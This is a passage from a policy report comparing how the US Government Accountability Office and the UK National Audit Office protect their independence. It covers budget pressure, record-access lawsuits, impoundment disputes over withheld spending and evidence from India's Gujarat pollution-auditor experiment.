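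The British auditor has much more freedom. The 2011 Act gives the Comptroller and Auditor General "complete discretion", including over whether and how to carry out a value-for-money examination. The auditor must have regard to proposals from the Committee of Public Accounts but can reject them. The two still work closely together. The NAO supports the committee at hearings twice a week while Parliament is sitting, and it would be odd for an auditor to ignore the committee that questions officials about the office's reports.

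An able and honest auditor can do more under the British rule, because Congress can fill GAO's timetable with minor studies that leave less time for important ones. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed that Congress drop low-impact mandates and let the Comptroller General decline some requests. The American rule works better if the auditor is timid or partisan, because a committee can insist on an audit the auditor would rather avoid, while British MPs could only propose it.

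The dispute over Eric Ueland makes the American rule look wiser than it did a few years ago, because if the Senate confirms him, he will directly choose only a very small share of GAO's work. He would still decide the staffing, scope and order of much of the rest, and an audit that arrives two years late may be of little use. The Foundation's proposal would increase his influence by letting him turn down requests, including those from the President's opponents.

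### Has the auditor only changed masters?

One objection to legislative audit is that it replaces dependence on the executive with dependence on the legislature. The auditor may come to fear the chair of an appropriations committee instead of the President, and some evidence suggests that this has happened.

In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records about an energy task force. It lost in district court and announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal. The Hill's *GOP Threats Halt GAO Cheney Suit* cites unnamed sources who said that Ted Stevens, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, had told Comptroller General David Walker to drop the case or face cuts to GAO's $440 million budget. Walker acknowledged meeting Stevens but denied that Stevens had made a threat. He confirmed that another lawmaker had threatened GAO's budget, though not recently, and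 said that lawmaker was in no position to carry out the threat.

GAO (2003) said it decided not to appeal after a thorough review of the ruling and "extensive outreach with congressional leadership". It also said it would never have sued without a written request from at least one full Senate committee. So Congress's wishes influenced the start of the case and probably its end. It is unclear whether money was decisive, because GAO also had a respectable legal reason to stop. An appeal might have turned one judge's unfavourable decision into a precedent that bound other courts.

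In all three episodes (2003, 2025 and 2026), Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and the pressure on GAO's budget that can be traced to named people or committees came from Republicans. Congress seldom has much reason to weaken GAO, which works for it. But the danger comes when the majority in Congress cares more about protecting its President than about checking the executive, which makes the auditor indirectly dependent on the executive again.

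Punishing an auditor through the legislature is at least less reliable. Senate Republicans refused to go along with the House in 2025 and again in their draft of November 2026. Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* quotes Walker, late in Dodaro's term, on "mixed views within Congress about GAO" at a time when the executive was "at war" with it. Mixed views protect the office because a legislature needs majorities in committees and on the floor, and in the American case in two chambers, whereas the head of an audited department can decide alone, in an afternoon, to punish an auditor.

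GAO also kept producing unwelcome findings under pressure. In June 2025 the House subcommittee proposed halving its budget, and in September 2026 GAO was still reporting illegal cancellations of spending. This is better evidence of independence than GAO's statements about itself, though nobody can count the findings it may have decided not to pursue because of the pressure.

A legislature can also weaken an auditor by ignoring its work. Congress invited GAO to testify 46 times in fiscal year 2025, down from 60 the year before and about half of GAO's target of 90. *A Strong GAO is Essential to Fiscal Responsibility* suggests the majority probably did not want to draw attention to criticism of the executive. That is plausible, but one year's drop is weak evidence, especially when a new Congress was still organising its committees. Members and witnesses also cited GAO's work in more than 185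 other hearings.

On balance, it is still better for an audit office to answer to the legislature than to the executive, because a legislature, unlike a department, includes the executive's opponents. The weak point is the yearly vote on the office's budget. If Congress funded GAO for several years at a time, a majority could not respond to one year's reports by cutting the next year's budget. Members would dislike giving up that control, partly for the legitimate reason that an audit office can also waste money.

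### John Bourn and the Tiner review

Rules that protect an auditor's findings can also protect an auditor who behaves badly. In Britain, for example, John Bourn stepped down as Comptroller and Auditor General in 2007 after an expenses scandal, according to Accountancy Age's *NAO comptroller appointed*. His job was to judge whether other public servants spent money well, so questions about his own spending damaged both him and the office.

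The law provided almost no way to address an auditor's conduct short of dismissal by a vote of both Houses. In practice, Bourn's discretion under the 1983 Act extended to how the office governed itself. He chose its non-executive advisers, who were the people best placed to challenge him.

*Proposed future governance framework* sets out three remedies that John Tiner considered in his review for the Public Accounts Commission. One was for Parliament to leave the law alone and the commission to tell each new auditor what standards it expected. Tiner thought a conscientious auditor could achieve much of the necessary change this way. But the commission might lack the expertise to set the standards, and an auditor with complete authority might give them less attention over the years.

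Parliament could instead have transferred all of the auditor's powers to a board. Tiner saw a "fatal flaw" in this, because the board would be responsible for audit judgements. He believed one named professional should form an audit opinion and answer for it, as a partner in an accounting firm does. A board might also soften harsh wording through negotiation, though Tiner did not put it that way.

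He proposed dividing the job between a board and the auditor. The board, with a majority of non-executives, would oversee strategy, budgets, internal controls and senior pay, and could question expenses claims. The auditor would run the office as chief executive and keep sole discretion over audit judgements, including findings and the form and tone of reports to Parliament.

The commission broadly agreed in March 2008, and the 2011 Act put the arrangement into law along with the ten-year term. Parliament made the board slightly smaller than the eleven members Tiner had proposed. The Public Accounts Commission appoints four of the five non-executives, and the Crown appoints the fifth, the chair, with Parliament's prior approval. The present chair, Fiona Reynolds, finishes her second and final three-year term in January 2027. Unlike the auditor, the chair may seek reappointment, but the chair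 does not decide what an audit report concludes.

A board could still damage an auditor by underfunding particular work. The Act guards against this by requiring the NAO to provide the resources the auditor's functions need. The auditor also prepares the annual estimate jointly with the NAO, so the board cannot quietly ask Parliament for less than the auditor wants.

The commission usefully departed from Tiner's proposal that the NAO's board appoint the firm that audits the NAO, perhaps with the commission's approval. According to the NAO, the commission appoints the firm itself. The firm checks the accounts and each year examines the value for money of one part of the office. Recent subjects have included human resources and governance. The commission also questions the NAO in public two or three times a year. Bourn's successors face much closer supervision than he did, and the departments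 they audit have no part in it.

### GAO's inspector general

GAO relies on an internal inspector general to audit and investigate the office. Under the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General appoints, supervises and can dismiss the inspector general. Under the Lima Declaration, this would count as internal audit. It is also close to the arrangement that legislative audit is supposed to avoid, in which the head of the audited body appoints and can dismiss the auditor.

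Congress has added several protections for the inspector general, most recently in 2024. The Comptroller General must give both chambers detailed reasons at least 30 days before dismissing or transferring the inspector general. Previously the reasons were due promptly after a dismissal, when Congress could do little about it. The Comptroller General must also pass on the inspector general's budget request unchanged, much as the President must with GAO's own request. The inspector general has access to all GAO records, hires the office's staff and has a separate lawyer. The inspector general's salary is $5,000 less than the Comptroller General's, with no bonuses.

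These rules make dismissing the inspector general awkward but not difficult. The statute lists no grounds that the Comptroller General must prove, and Congress can stop a dismissal only by persuading the Comptroller General or passing a law within the 30 days. The inspector general also sends twice-yearly reports to the Comptroller General, who has 30 days to forward them to Congress with comments. This matters less than the power to dismiss, because the delay is short and the statute does not let the Comptroller General withhold a report.

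The inspector general's office has 17 staff and $4.9 million in fiscal year 2026, about half of one per cent of GAO's resources. It has probably been adequate under Comptrollers General whom both parties trusted, but it would be a weaker safeguard against one who wanted to misuse GAO, because he or she could replace the inspector general within about a month of arriving. Congress could follow Britain and have a committee appoint GAO's inspector general, preferably with the minority's consent.

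### Peer review

Supervisors can check an auditor's spending and conduct more easily than the quality of its audits, which other auditors have to judge. American government auditing standards, which GAO writes, require an outside review of an audit organisation's quality controls at least once every three years. GAO has invited teams from other countries' audit offices to review its controls. In Britain the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates company auditors, inspects a sample of the NAO's financial audits.

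Peer reviewers typically pick some finished audits and test whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether staff followed the office's procedures. This helps catch careless work and makes it riskier for a new head to order staff to change a conclusion, because the working papers would no longer match the report. Reviewers from other national audit offices may be a little lenient, since they expect to be reviewed in return, but they don't depend on the government that the office audits.

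Peer review is much less likely to catch an auditor who avoids awkward subjects. Reviewers start from the audits the office has completed, so an office that carefully examined only safe programmes could pass every time.

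## How the auditor gets records and what its findings can compel

An auditor with a secure job and enough money still depends on the audited body for evidence. American and British law both give the auditor a right to see government records, but GAO lost when it went to court to enforce that right against the White House. GAO and the NAO have even less power after they publish a report, because neither can order a department to act on it. American law makes one large exception by letting GAO sue to make the executive release money that Congress has appropriated, but a dispute over $810 million in September 2026 shows how hard that power is to use.

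### From a request to a lawsuit

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires every federal agency to give the Comptroller General information about its duties, activities, organisation and finances. GAO's staff normally just ask for it. If a record doesn't arrive within a reasonable time, the statute provides a formal procedure.

1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority for inspecting the record and the reason for wanting it.
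2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe anything withheld and explain why.
3. If GAO still hasn't seen the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the President, the director of OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington, through a lawyer of his or her own choosing.
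5. If the court orders the agency head to produce the record and he or she disobeys, the court can punish that as contempt.

The procedure takes at least 40 days, on top of the time GAO has already spent asking for the records. An agency that wants to delay an audit until after a budget vote can gain several weeks this way at little risk.

GAO can't sue for a record in three situations. The first is when the record relates to activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is when another statute specifically exempts the record. The third is when the President or the director of OMB certifies, within 20 days of GAO's report, that the record falls under one of two Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which broadly cover internal deliberations and law-enforcement files, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially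 the operations of the Government".

Neither official may delegate signing the certificate, and it must include a complete explanation, which makes signing politically awkward. But GAO cannot contest the reasons under the statute, and one of the two officials runs an office that GAO frequently audits. The secrecy argument for such a block is also weaker than it looks, because GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaking it.

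The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* describes how the procedure worked in 2000, when a House committee wanted to know how the executive branch approved United Nations peacekeeping operations. GAO sent formal demands to the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, which advises the President. The State Department negotiated and gave GAO reasonable access. The Defense Department refused at first and reached an agreement only after GAO reported the refusal. The threat of a lawsuit led both departments to cooperate, without GAO having to file one. The National Security Council refused, and the director of OMB signed a certificate that prevented GAO from suing.

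### *Walker v. Cheney*

GAO had the power to sue for records since 1980 but first used it in 2002, in a lawsuit over Vice President Cheney's energy task force, which President George W. Bush had set up. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, had asked GAO to investigate the task force in April 2001 after hearing that political donors were among the outsiders attending its meetings.

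According to *Walker v. Cheney*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, GAO asked who had attended the task force's meetings, which outsiders Cheney and his staff had met, when and where they met, how those outsiders were chosen, and what the exercise cost. GAO at first also requested minutes, notes and the material that visitors had presented, but Walker dropped that request. Cheney's lawyers supplied some expense records and eventually the names of six staff, but denied that GAO had any authority to investigate the rest.

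| Step | Date | Days since the formal request |
|---|---|---|
| Walker writes to Cheney | 18 July 2001 | 0 |
| GAO reports the refusal | 17 August 2001 | 30 |
| Last day for a certificate | 6 September 2001 | 50 |
| GAO sues | 22 February 2002 | 219 |
| Court dismisses the case | 9 December 2002 | 509 |

Walker caused part of the delay before the lawsuit by setting the dispute aside after the attacks of 11 September. Surprisingly, neither Bush nor the director of OMB signed a certificate, although doing so might have ended the dispute. Perhaps they did not want to imply that the statute applied to the Vice President.

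#### Why the court dismissed the case

GAO cited its duty to investigate "all matters related to" the use of public money, and pointed out that the task force had used offices, telephones and salaried staff. Cheney replied that GAO was exceeding its authority and interfering with the executive's constitutional functions.

Judge John Bates decided neither point because he found that Walker lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury of their own. Walker had lost nothing personally, and his official interest was only that of an agent acting for Congress. So Bates asked whether Congress had been injured, and found the harm to its general work of legislating and overseeing the executive "too vague and amorphous" to count. He relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court refused to let six members of Congress challenge a law that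 they thought weakened the legislature.

It also mattered that neither chamber of Congress, nor any committee, had subpoenaed the records or authorised the lawsuit. Four senators who chaired committees or subcommittees had urged Walker to continue, but Bates noted that they had not signed as chairmen or used committee letterhead.

*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, a document circulated in the House, objected that every enforcement official's interest is institutional, so the court's reasoning would also prevent the head of the Environmental Protection Agency from suing polluters and the Attorney General from prosecuting criminals. But those officials act for the United States, which the Constitution expects the executive to represent in court, and the Comptroller General can't easily claim to do the same after *Bowsher*. The better criticism is that Bates required new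 approval from Congress for a lawsuit that Congress had already authorised by statute.

#### After the ruling

GAO said it thought the decision was wrong but that an appeal would be expensive and take years. It also stressed that Bates had not ruled on its right to records, so agencies still had to provide them. That was true, but the right was worth less if GAO could not enforce it. In August 2003 GAO published its report on the task force without most of what it had asked for, and could not determine how much outsiders had shaped the policy.

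The Congressional Research Service thought the ruling's effect depended on how far other judges would extend it. GAO would lose little if the ruling covered only the President and Vice President, because it mostly audits agencies, but if the ruling covered agencies too, GAO would lose the threat that had worked on the Defense Department.

In January 2017 Congress tried to repair the damage with the GAO Access and Oversight Act. The Act authorises the Comptroller General to obtain whatever agency records the job requires, "including through the bringing of civil actions". Courts must treat that authorisation as continuing in force until Congress repeals it, which addresses Bates's doubt about whether the Congress then sitting had approved the lawsuit.

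The Act does not clearly answer his other objection. The standing requirement comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot turn a vague injury into a concrete one by passing a law. Another judge could accept that Congress wanted GAO to sue and still find that GAO had suffered no injury a court could remedy. No court appears to have tested this. GAO would have a much better chance if a committee first subpoenaed the same records, because earlier cases had accepted that a chamber or committee could sue over information it had itself demanded.

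#### Records held by companies

GAO can seek a private company's records more quickly, because the Comptroller General can issue a subpoena without two 20-day waits, and can sue if the company refuses. The Congressional Research Service saw little reason to think *Walker* would weaken this power, since a dispute with a company is not a dispute between branches of government.

But GAO can subpoena records only where it already has a right to them by law or by the company's agreement. In practice, that right usually comes from a government contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court let GAO examine a drug company's direct costs for products it sold to the government, but generally not its spending on research, marketing or administration. An AGI developer with federal contracts could make a similar argument for withholding its research records, which an auditor of its safety practices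 would most want to see.

### The British right of access

Under section 8 of Britain's National Audit Act 1983, the Comptroller and Auditor General may see, at all reasonable times, any document he or she reasonably requires for a value-for-money examination, and may demand explanations from whoever holds it. The section requires no formal letter or 20-day wait, and it does not let a minister block access by issuing a certificate.

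The section doesn't say what happens if a department refuses. The auditor could presumably ask a court to enforce the right, but the practical remedy is to tell the Committee of Public Accounts. The committee can summon the department's most senior official, who is personally answerable to Parliament for its spending, and ask why the department withheld the file. Few officials would want to defend a refusal in public. This remedy depends on MPs being willing to embarrass the government, but it is faster than a lawsuit and doesn't require anyone to prove an injury.

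American law gives the auditor more detailed enforcement powers, but it also contains detailed exceptions. The British right of access has worked with fewer enforcement provisions, probably because the executive depends on Parliament and its officials expect to appear before the committee again. Copying the British wording into a setting without such a committee would be risky.

Section 8 covers only documents in the custody or control of the body under examination, so a contractor's internal papers fall outside it unless another law or the contract provides access. In both countries, an auditor can insist on seeing a record that it knows or suspects exists, but it has to rely on interviews, informants and inconsistencies to discover the rest, a limitation that no drafting can remove.

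### Secret programmes

Intelligence agencies are the clearest example of audited bodies that can lawfully refuse GAO, and the closest precedent for a government project to build AGI in secret. When the President designates activities as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, GAO still has a legal right to inspect but can't sue to enforce it. Agencies' general duty to give GAO information also doesn't cover certain spending that officials may approve without the usual receipts.

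GAO's experience with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) shows what happens when an auditor has a right to records but no way to enforce it. GAO did some work at the CIA after the agency was created, but stopped in the early 1960s because the CIA would not give it enough access to do the job properly. In 1988 Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress had made its two intelligence committees the exclusive overseers of intelligence activities, and so had excluded GAO. In 2001 GAO told Congress that it had broad authority to evaluate CIA programmes but no practical way to compel cooperation.

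Congress responded in 2010 by requiring the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, to write rules on GAO's access. Under the resulting 2011 directive, agencies must cooperate with GAO and may not refuse merely because a subject concerns intelligence. But the directive generally bars them from giving GAO information for reviews of what it calls core activities, which include collecting intelligence, analysing it and paying for it. So GAO can more easily review how an agency hires staff or buys buildings than whether its main work succeeds.

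These legal limits depend on who runs the programme and how the President designates it, not on secrecy alone. GAO has staff with high security clearances who examine classified weapons programmes, and it releases public versions of many of the resulting reports. It could probably audit much of a secret AGI project run by the Defense Department or the Energy Department, but it might have to rely on goodwill if the President placed the same project in an intelligence agency.

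The NAO has fared better with British intelligence. It audits the agencies' accounts, although the government publishes only a summary of them. In 2003 it reported on the new headquarters of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and found that the cost of moving the computers had grown to several times the first estimate. Auditors could therefore criticise the management of a secret organisation without exposing its operations.

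Even a strong right of access can fail if nobody outside the audited body knows what the money is for. During the 1970s, successive British governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, and most of Parliament learned of it only when a minister announced it in 1980. The governments had recorded the spending under general headings in the ordinary defence budget. In 1982, after most of the money had been spent, the Committee of Public Accounts complained that the government should have disclosed a project of that size earlier.

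### After publication

A department can also influence a report before it is published. Both offices show a draft to the audited body, which helps catch errors but gives officials a chance to argue about wording. American law limits this by generally giving an agency no more than 30 days to comment. The NAO asks departments to agree the facts in a report, which can take longer, but the auditor decides the conclusions. No department in either country can forbid publication, though the member of Congress who requested a GAO report can delay its release for up to 30 days.

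In Britain, the Committee of Public Accounts holds hearings on many of the NAO's reports. It usually questions the senior official in charge of the department's money rather than the minister, which keeps the discussion on how the department carried out a policy. The committee then publishes its own report with recommendations. The government normally replies within two months in a document called a Treasury minute, stating whether it accepts each recommendation and when it expects to finish carrying it out. Later progress reports show which commitments it has met.

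This process turns a finding into a series of public commitments with dates. A department doesn't have to accept any recommendation, and a determined minister can reject one in a single paragraph. But the rejection has to be public, and the official who appears at the next hearing will have to explain the result.

The American system depends less on hearings. The head of an agency must send Congress a written statement of what the agency has done or plans to do about each GAO recommendation. GAO publishes its recommendations, follows up on them, and marks each one as open, implemented or closed without implementation. It also writes to the heads of major agencies about the open recommendations it considers most important.

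#### What the implementation rate measures

GAO's best-known measure is the share of recommendations from four years earlier that agencies have implemented. GAO waits four years because many changes take that long, and because agencies rarely act on a recommendation they have ignored for longer. The target is 80 per cent, and in the early 2020s the result was usually around 75 per cent.

Because of the long wait, the rate for fiscal year 2026 covers recommendations that GAO made in 2022. The rate for those made in 2025, when relations between GAO and the White House became openly hostile, won't be known until 2029. GAO reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2026, in line with its five-year average, but much of that may also come from older work.

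The rate has other weaknesses as evidence of influence. GAO's own staff decide whether an agency has done enough. A recommendation to update a manual counts as much as one to rebuild a failing programme, so an auditor could improve the score by asking for less. An agency may also have already planned the change. GAO's figure is not comparable with the NAO's 96 per cent, because GAO counts recommendations that agencies carried out and the NAO counts those that government accepted.

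An implementation rate of about three-quarters is still respectable for an office that cannot give orders. But most recommendations concern problems that the agency wants to solve, or at least doesn't mind solving. Compliance is harder to get for GAO's legal decisions on withheld spending, because it requires a President to stop doing something the President wants to do. These decisions usually contain no recommendations, so they don't affect the rate.

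### Impoundment

Impoundment means the executive withholds money that the legislature has ordered it to spend. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after the executive tried to withhold appropriated funds. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, the Act permits two kinds of withholding, and the President must send Congress a special message for either.

A deferral temporarily delays spending. The President may defer spending to prepare for contingencies or to save money through greater efficiency, but not simply because he or she dislikes the programme, and not beyond the end of the fiscal year. A rescission permanently cancels spending, and the President may propose one for any reason, including policy. The executive can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must release it if Congress has not passed a bill to cancel it by then.

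GAO reviews each message and tells Congress whether it complies with the Act. It also reports withholding that the President has not declared. If the executive still doesn't release the money, the Comptroller General can file an explanatory statement with Congress and then sue after 25 days of a congressional session have passed. A court in 1987, quoted in a later case involving the America First Legal Foundation, described Congress's silence during that period as "tacit approval" for GAO to sue on behalf of the legislative branch.

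The Comptroller General has used this power once, in 1975, when Elmer Staats sued over housing money that President Ford's administration was withholding. The administration released the money and the case ended, so no court ruled on whether the Constitution allows such a lawsuit.

One successful threat in fifty years may mean that the power deters Presidents, or that GAO seldom needs it. According to Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight*, Congress and the executive have settled most disputes over spending law politically. It is often unclear who has suffered an injury that a court would recognise, and spending laws frequently leave the details to agencies. Political settlement relies on a President who cares about GAO's opinion or fears Congress's response.

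#### The Supreme Court's order of 2025

In 2025 GAO found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, the Head Start preschool programme, disaster relief, medical research and libraries, as Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* recounts. GAO was examining 39 cases in April of that year, according to KUOW's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the law*.

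GAO did not sue, but several organisations that depended on American foreign aid did, among them the AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition. They asked the courts to make the administration spend what Congress had appropriated. They won an order from a district judge but lost it on appeal in August. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that only GAO could sue when a President withholds funds under the 1974 Act. The judges narrowed their opinion about two weeks later.

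At the end of August, the administration had already sent Congress a message proposing to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. Critics call this a pocket rescission, and no President had attempted one for nearly 50 years. A district judge again ordered the administration to spend the money.

On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order. In a brief explanation, the Court said mainly that the government had made a "sufficient showing" that the 1974 Act barred the groups from suing, and that the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to them. It added that the suspension was not a final decision on the merits. But the money expired four days later, so the suspension had nearly the same effect on these groups as a final ruling against them.

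Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed to a clause under which the Act does not affect anyone's claims in litigation over an impoundment. This seems a serious problem for the majority. Congress passed the Act to restrain Presidents who withheld money, and it would be odd if it had also abolished other people's lawsuits to stop them.

#### Decision B-338788

On Friday 25 September 2026, President Trump proposed to cancel about $810 million from 11 accounts, mostly for health, education and other domestic programmes. OMB immediately withheld the money. The fiscal year ended the following Wednesday and the House was away until after the November election, so Congress could not realistically respond in time.

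GAO took four days to reach decision B-338788, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), which concludes that a rescission proposal does not permit the President to withhold money beyond its expiry date. The Act requires the executive to release the money unless Congress completes a bill to cancel it, and five days without action from Congress does not meet that condition. GAO also relied on the Act's legislative history, Supreme Court precedent and the Constitution's grant of spending power to Congress. It took no position on whether the programmes deserved the money.

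The White House answers that the Act doesn't expressly forbid a late proposal, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). That is correct, but this reading would let a President use the Act's procedure for approving cancellations to avoid approval. If a President may hold money until it expires merely by asking Congress to cancel it, he or she could ask in mid-August each year and cancel any appropriation due to expire on 30 September, even if Congress never agreed.

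Instead of answering this argument in public, Vought accused GAO of making its legal assessments "based on whether Democrats are in the White House". Republicans who share that view often cite GAO's 2021 finding that President Biden's pause in spending on a border wall was lawful. One decision in a Democrat's favour is weak evidence of bias, and Vought's accusation does not address how GAO read the Act in 2026.

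The finding did not release the money, though it had some political effect. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among those who condemned the cancellation. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was more cautious. He said many Republicans agreed with some of the cuts and that he expected the courts to have the final word, while Democrats planned to tighten the next spending bills (Freking (2026), *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

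#### Why GAO has not sued

By mid-November 2026, GAO had still not sued the administration, although members of both parties had urged it to, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*. An agency spokesperson had earlier called a lawsuit a "last resort" in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*.

Gene Dodaro told Politico (2025) shortly before he left office that he hadn't sued because other people already were, and that he would not be "cajoled" into joining them. He also admitted that the Supreme Court's order had surprised him. His first reason was sensible until that order but became much weaker afterward, because GAO can't rely on other plaintiffs to enforce the Act if the Act bars them from suing.

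David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Talking Points Memo that GAO had done "so very little" about impoundment that he was no longer convinced Dodaro's departure would matter much. In January 2026 the legal scholar Matthew Lawrence also argued, in *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield*, that GAO should use its power to sue. Their criticism has force, since a threat that GAO never carries out will eventually stop working. But GAO also has reasons for caution. A defeat in the Supreme Court could destroy the power for every later Comptroller General, and House Republicans were already trying to bar GAO from spending money on such lawsuits.

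Timing is an even bigger obstacle to challenging a pocket rescission, because GAO can't use its power to sue under the Act before the money expires. If GAO had filed its explanatory statement on 29 September 2026, the day it published its decision, the 25-day wait would have ended on 24 October at the earliest, more than three weeks after the money expired. Courts have generally been willing to preserve an appropriation only if somebody sued before it lapsed.

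People who had lost grants acted faster. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) describes lawsuits that states, housing groups and an association of education grant recipients filed on the last two days of the fiscal year. The housing groups sued over $56 million, about 7 per cent of the total, and a judge quickly paused the deadline on their grants. Because this money was for domestic programmes, the administration can't cite harm to foreign affairs as it did in 2025. It can still argue that the 1974 Act lets only GAO sue.

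#### Whether the power to sue is constitutional

If GAO did sue, the administration would probably argue that it had no right to. *Bowsher* bars an official whom Congress can dismiss from executing the law, and *Slaughter* counts suing in the name of the United States as executive power, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The appeals court that limited these lawsuits to GAO in August 2025 may have helped the administration's case, because it described the Comptroller General's role in a way that sounds much like executing the law. Thompson Grants' *Appeals Court Rules Only GAO Can Sue Against Funding Freezes* quotes the court calling the Comptroller General "an enforcer of the statutory scheme".

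GAO's best reply is that it would sue on behalf of Congress rather than the United States. It would be defending Congress's own power over spending, would sue government officials rather than private citizens, and could sue only after Congress had had 25 days to object. Such a suit would not closely resemble the Federal Trade Commission's cases against companies.

That reply raises the problem in *Walker v. Cheney* again, where Bates accepted that the Comptroller General was acting for Congress but dismissed the case because Congress's injury was too abstract. The more GAO resembles an agent of Congress rather than an independent enforcer, the weaker the objection under *Bowsher* becomes, but the more GAO needs to show that Congress has suffered a real injury.

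GAO has a better chance of showing a concrete injury over impoundment than it did over a missing list of meetings, because Congress has lost control of a definite sum that it appropriated by law. In 2020 the appeals court in Washington let the House of Representatives sue over money that President Trump had spent on a border wall without its approval, although the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute ended. A GAO lawsuit over impoundment looks defensible, but it would be optimistic to assume that it would succeed before the present Supreme Court.

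In the worst case, courts could accept both arguments, leaving nobody able to enforce the Act in court. They would exclude grant recipients because the Act gives the right to sue to GAO, and exclude GAO because the Constitution doesn't allow it to sue. Judges might be reluctant to go that far, and a ruling against GAO would at least weaken the case for excluding everyone else.

Even if the power to bring these lawsuits is constitutional, Goldsmith (2026) points out in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?* that they won't happen if the Comptroller General doesn't want them to. Ueland, the nominee, supported "restoring impoundment authority" to the President in written answers to the Senate in 2025. Congress could still hold hearings under a lenient Comptroller General, but the 1974 Act could be left without its only recognised enforcer for a whole term.

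Congress could reduce both risks by having GAO decide whether the executive had withheld money unlawfully and leaving the lawsuits to others. A new statute would expressly let states, grant recipients and either chamber of Congress sue, without a 25-day wait. GAO would give up its own power to sue, which it has hardly ever used, and its protection against dismissal would be easier to defend in court. The President would almost certainly veto the bill, so passing it would take either a different President or two-thirds of each chamber.

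## Evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report

The law and history of GAO and the NAO show which protections the offices have and how those protections held up when politicians tested them, but not whether either office would have written softer reports without them. Researchers have come closer to answering that question by comparing auditors who do similar work under different rules, including pollution auditors in India and state auditors in the US.

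The case for an independent auditor combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first, that auditors report more truthfully when the audited body cannot hire, pay or dismiss them, has good experimental support. The second, that truthful reports change how the audited body behaves, has a fair amount. The third, that a long term of office helps to produce one or both of these results, has hardly any.

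### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of whether it matters who hires and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting plants to choose and pay a private firm to audit them each year. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

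The rules already gave auditors some reason to be honest. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for false reporting. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably inventing readings.

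The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new four-part system for 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept the old system.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
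3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which gave the researchers an independent measure of pollution under both systems. The difference was clear for suspended particles in chimney gas. Auditors under the old system tended to report a figure slightly below the legal limit, which made the plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

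| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for particles | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers to record a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

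In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new system. The change in reporting therefore did not come only from better auditors replacing worse ones.

The experiment has some weaknesses. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, although the share was similar in both groups. The direct comparison with the engineers' readings covers only one season. The new system also reduced false reporting without ending it, leaving a gap between 39% and 14%. Still, the effect is large, and random selection makes other explanations unlikely.

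### Was it the payment or the checking?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks, because the researchers introduced all three together. They had too few plants to test each one alone. This limits how far the result applies to legislative audit. The departments that GAO and the NAO examine don't choose their auditor or control its budget, but nobody repeats a fifth of either office's work within weeks. If most of the improvement in Gujarat came from the rechecks, independence alone would achieve much less.

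Two findings suggest that checking auditors' work had an effect of its own. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. Auditors who had recently faced a recheck also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plant still hired and paid them. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

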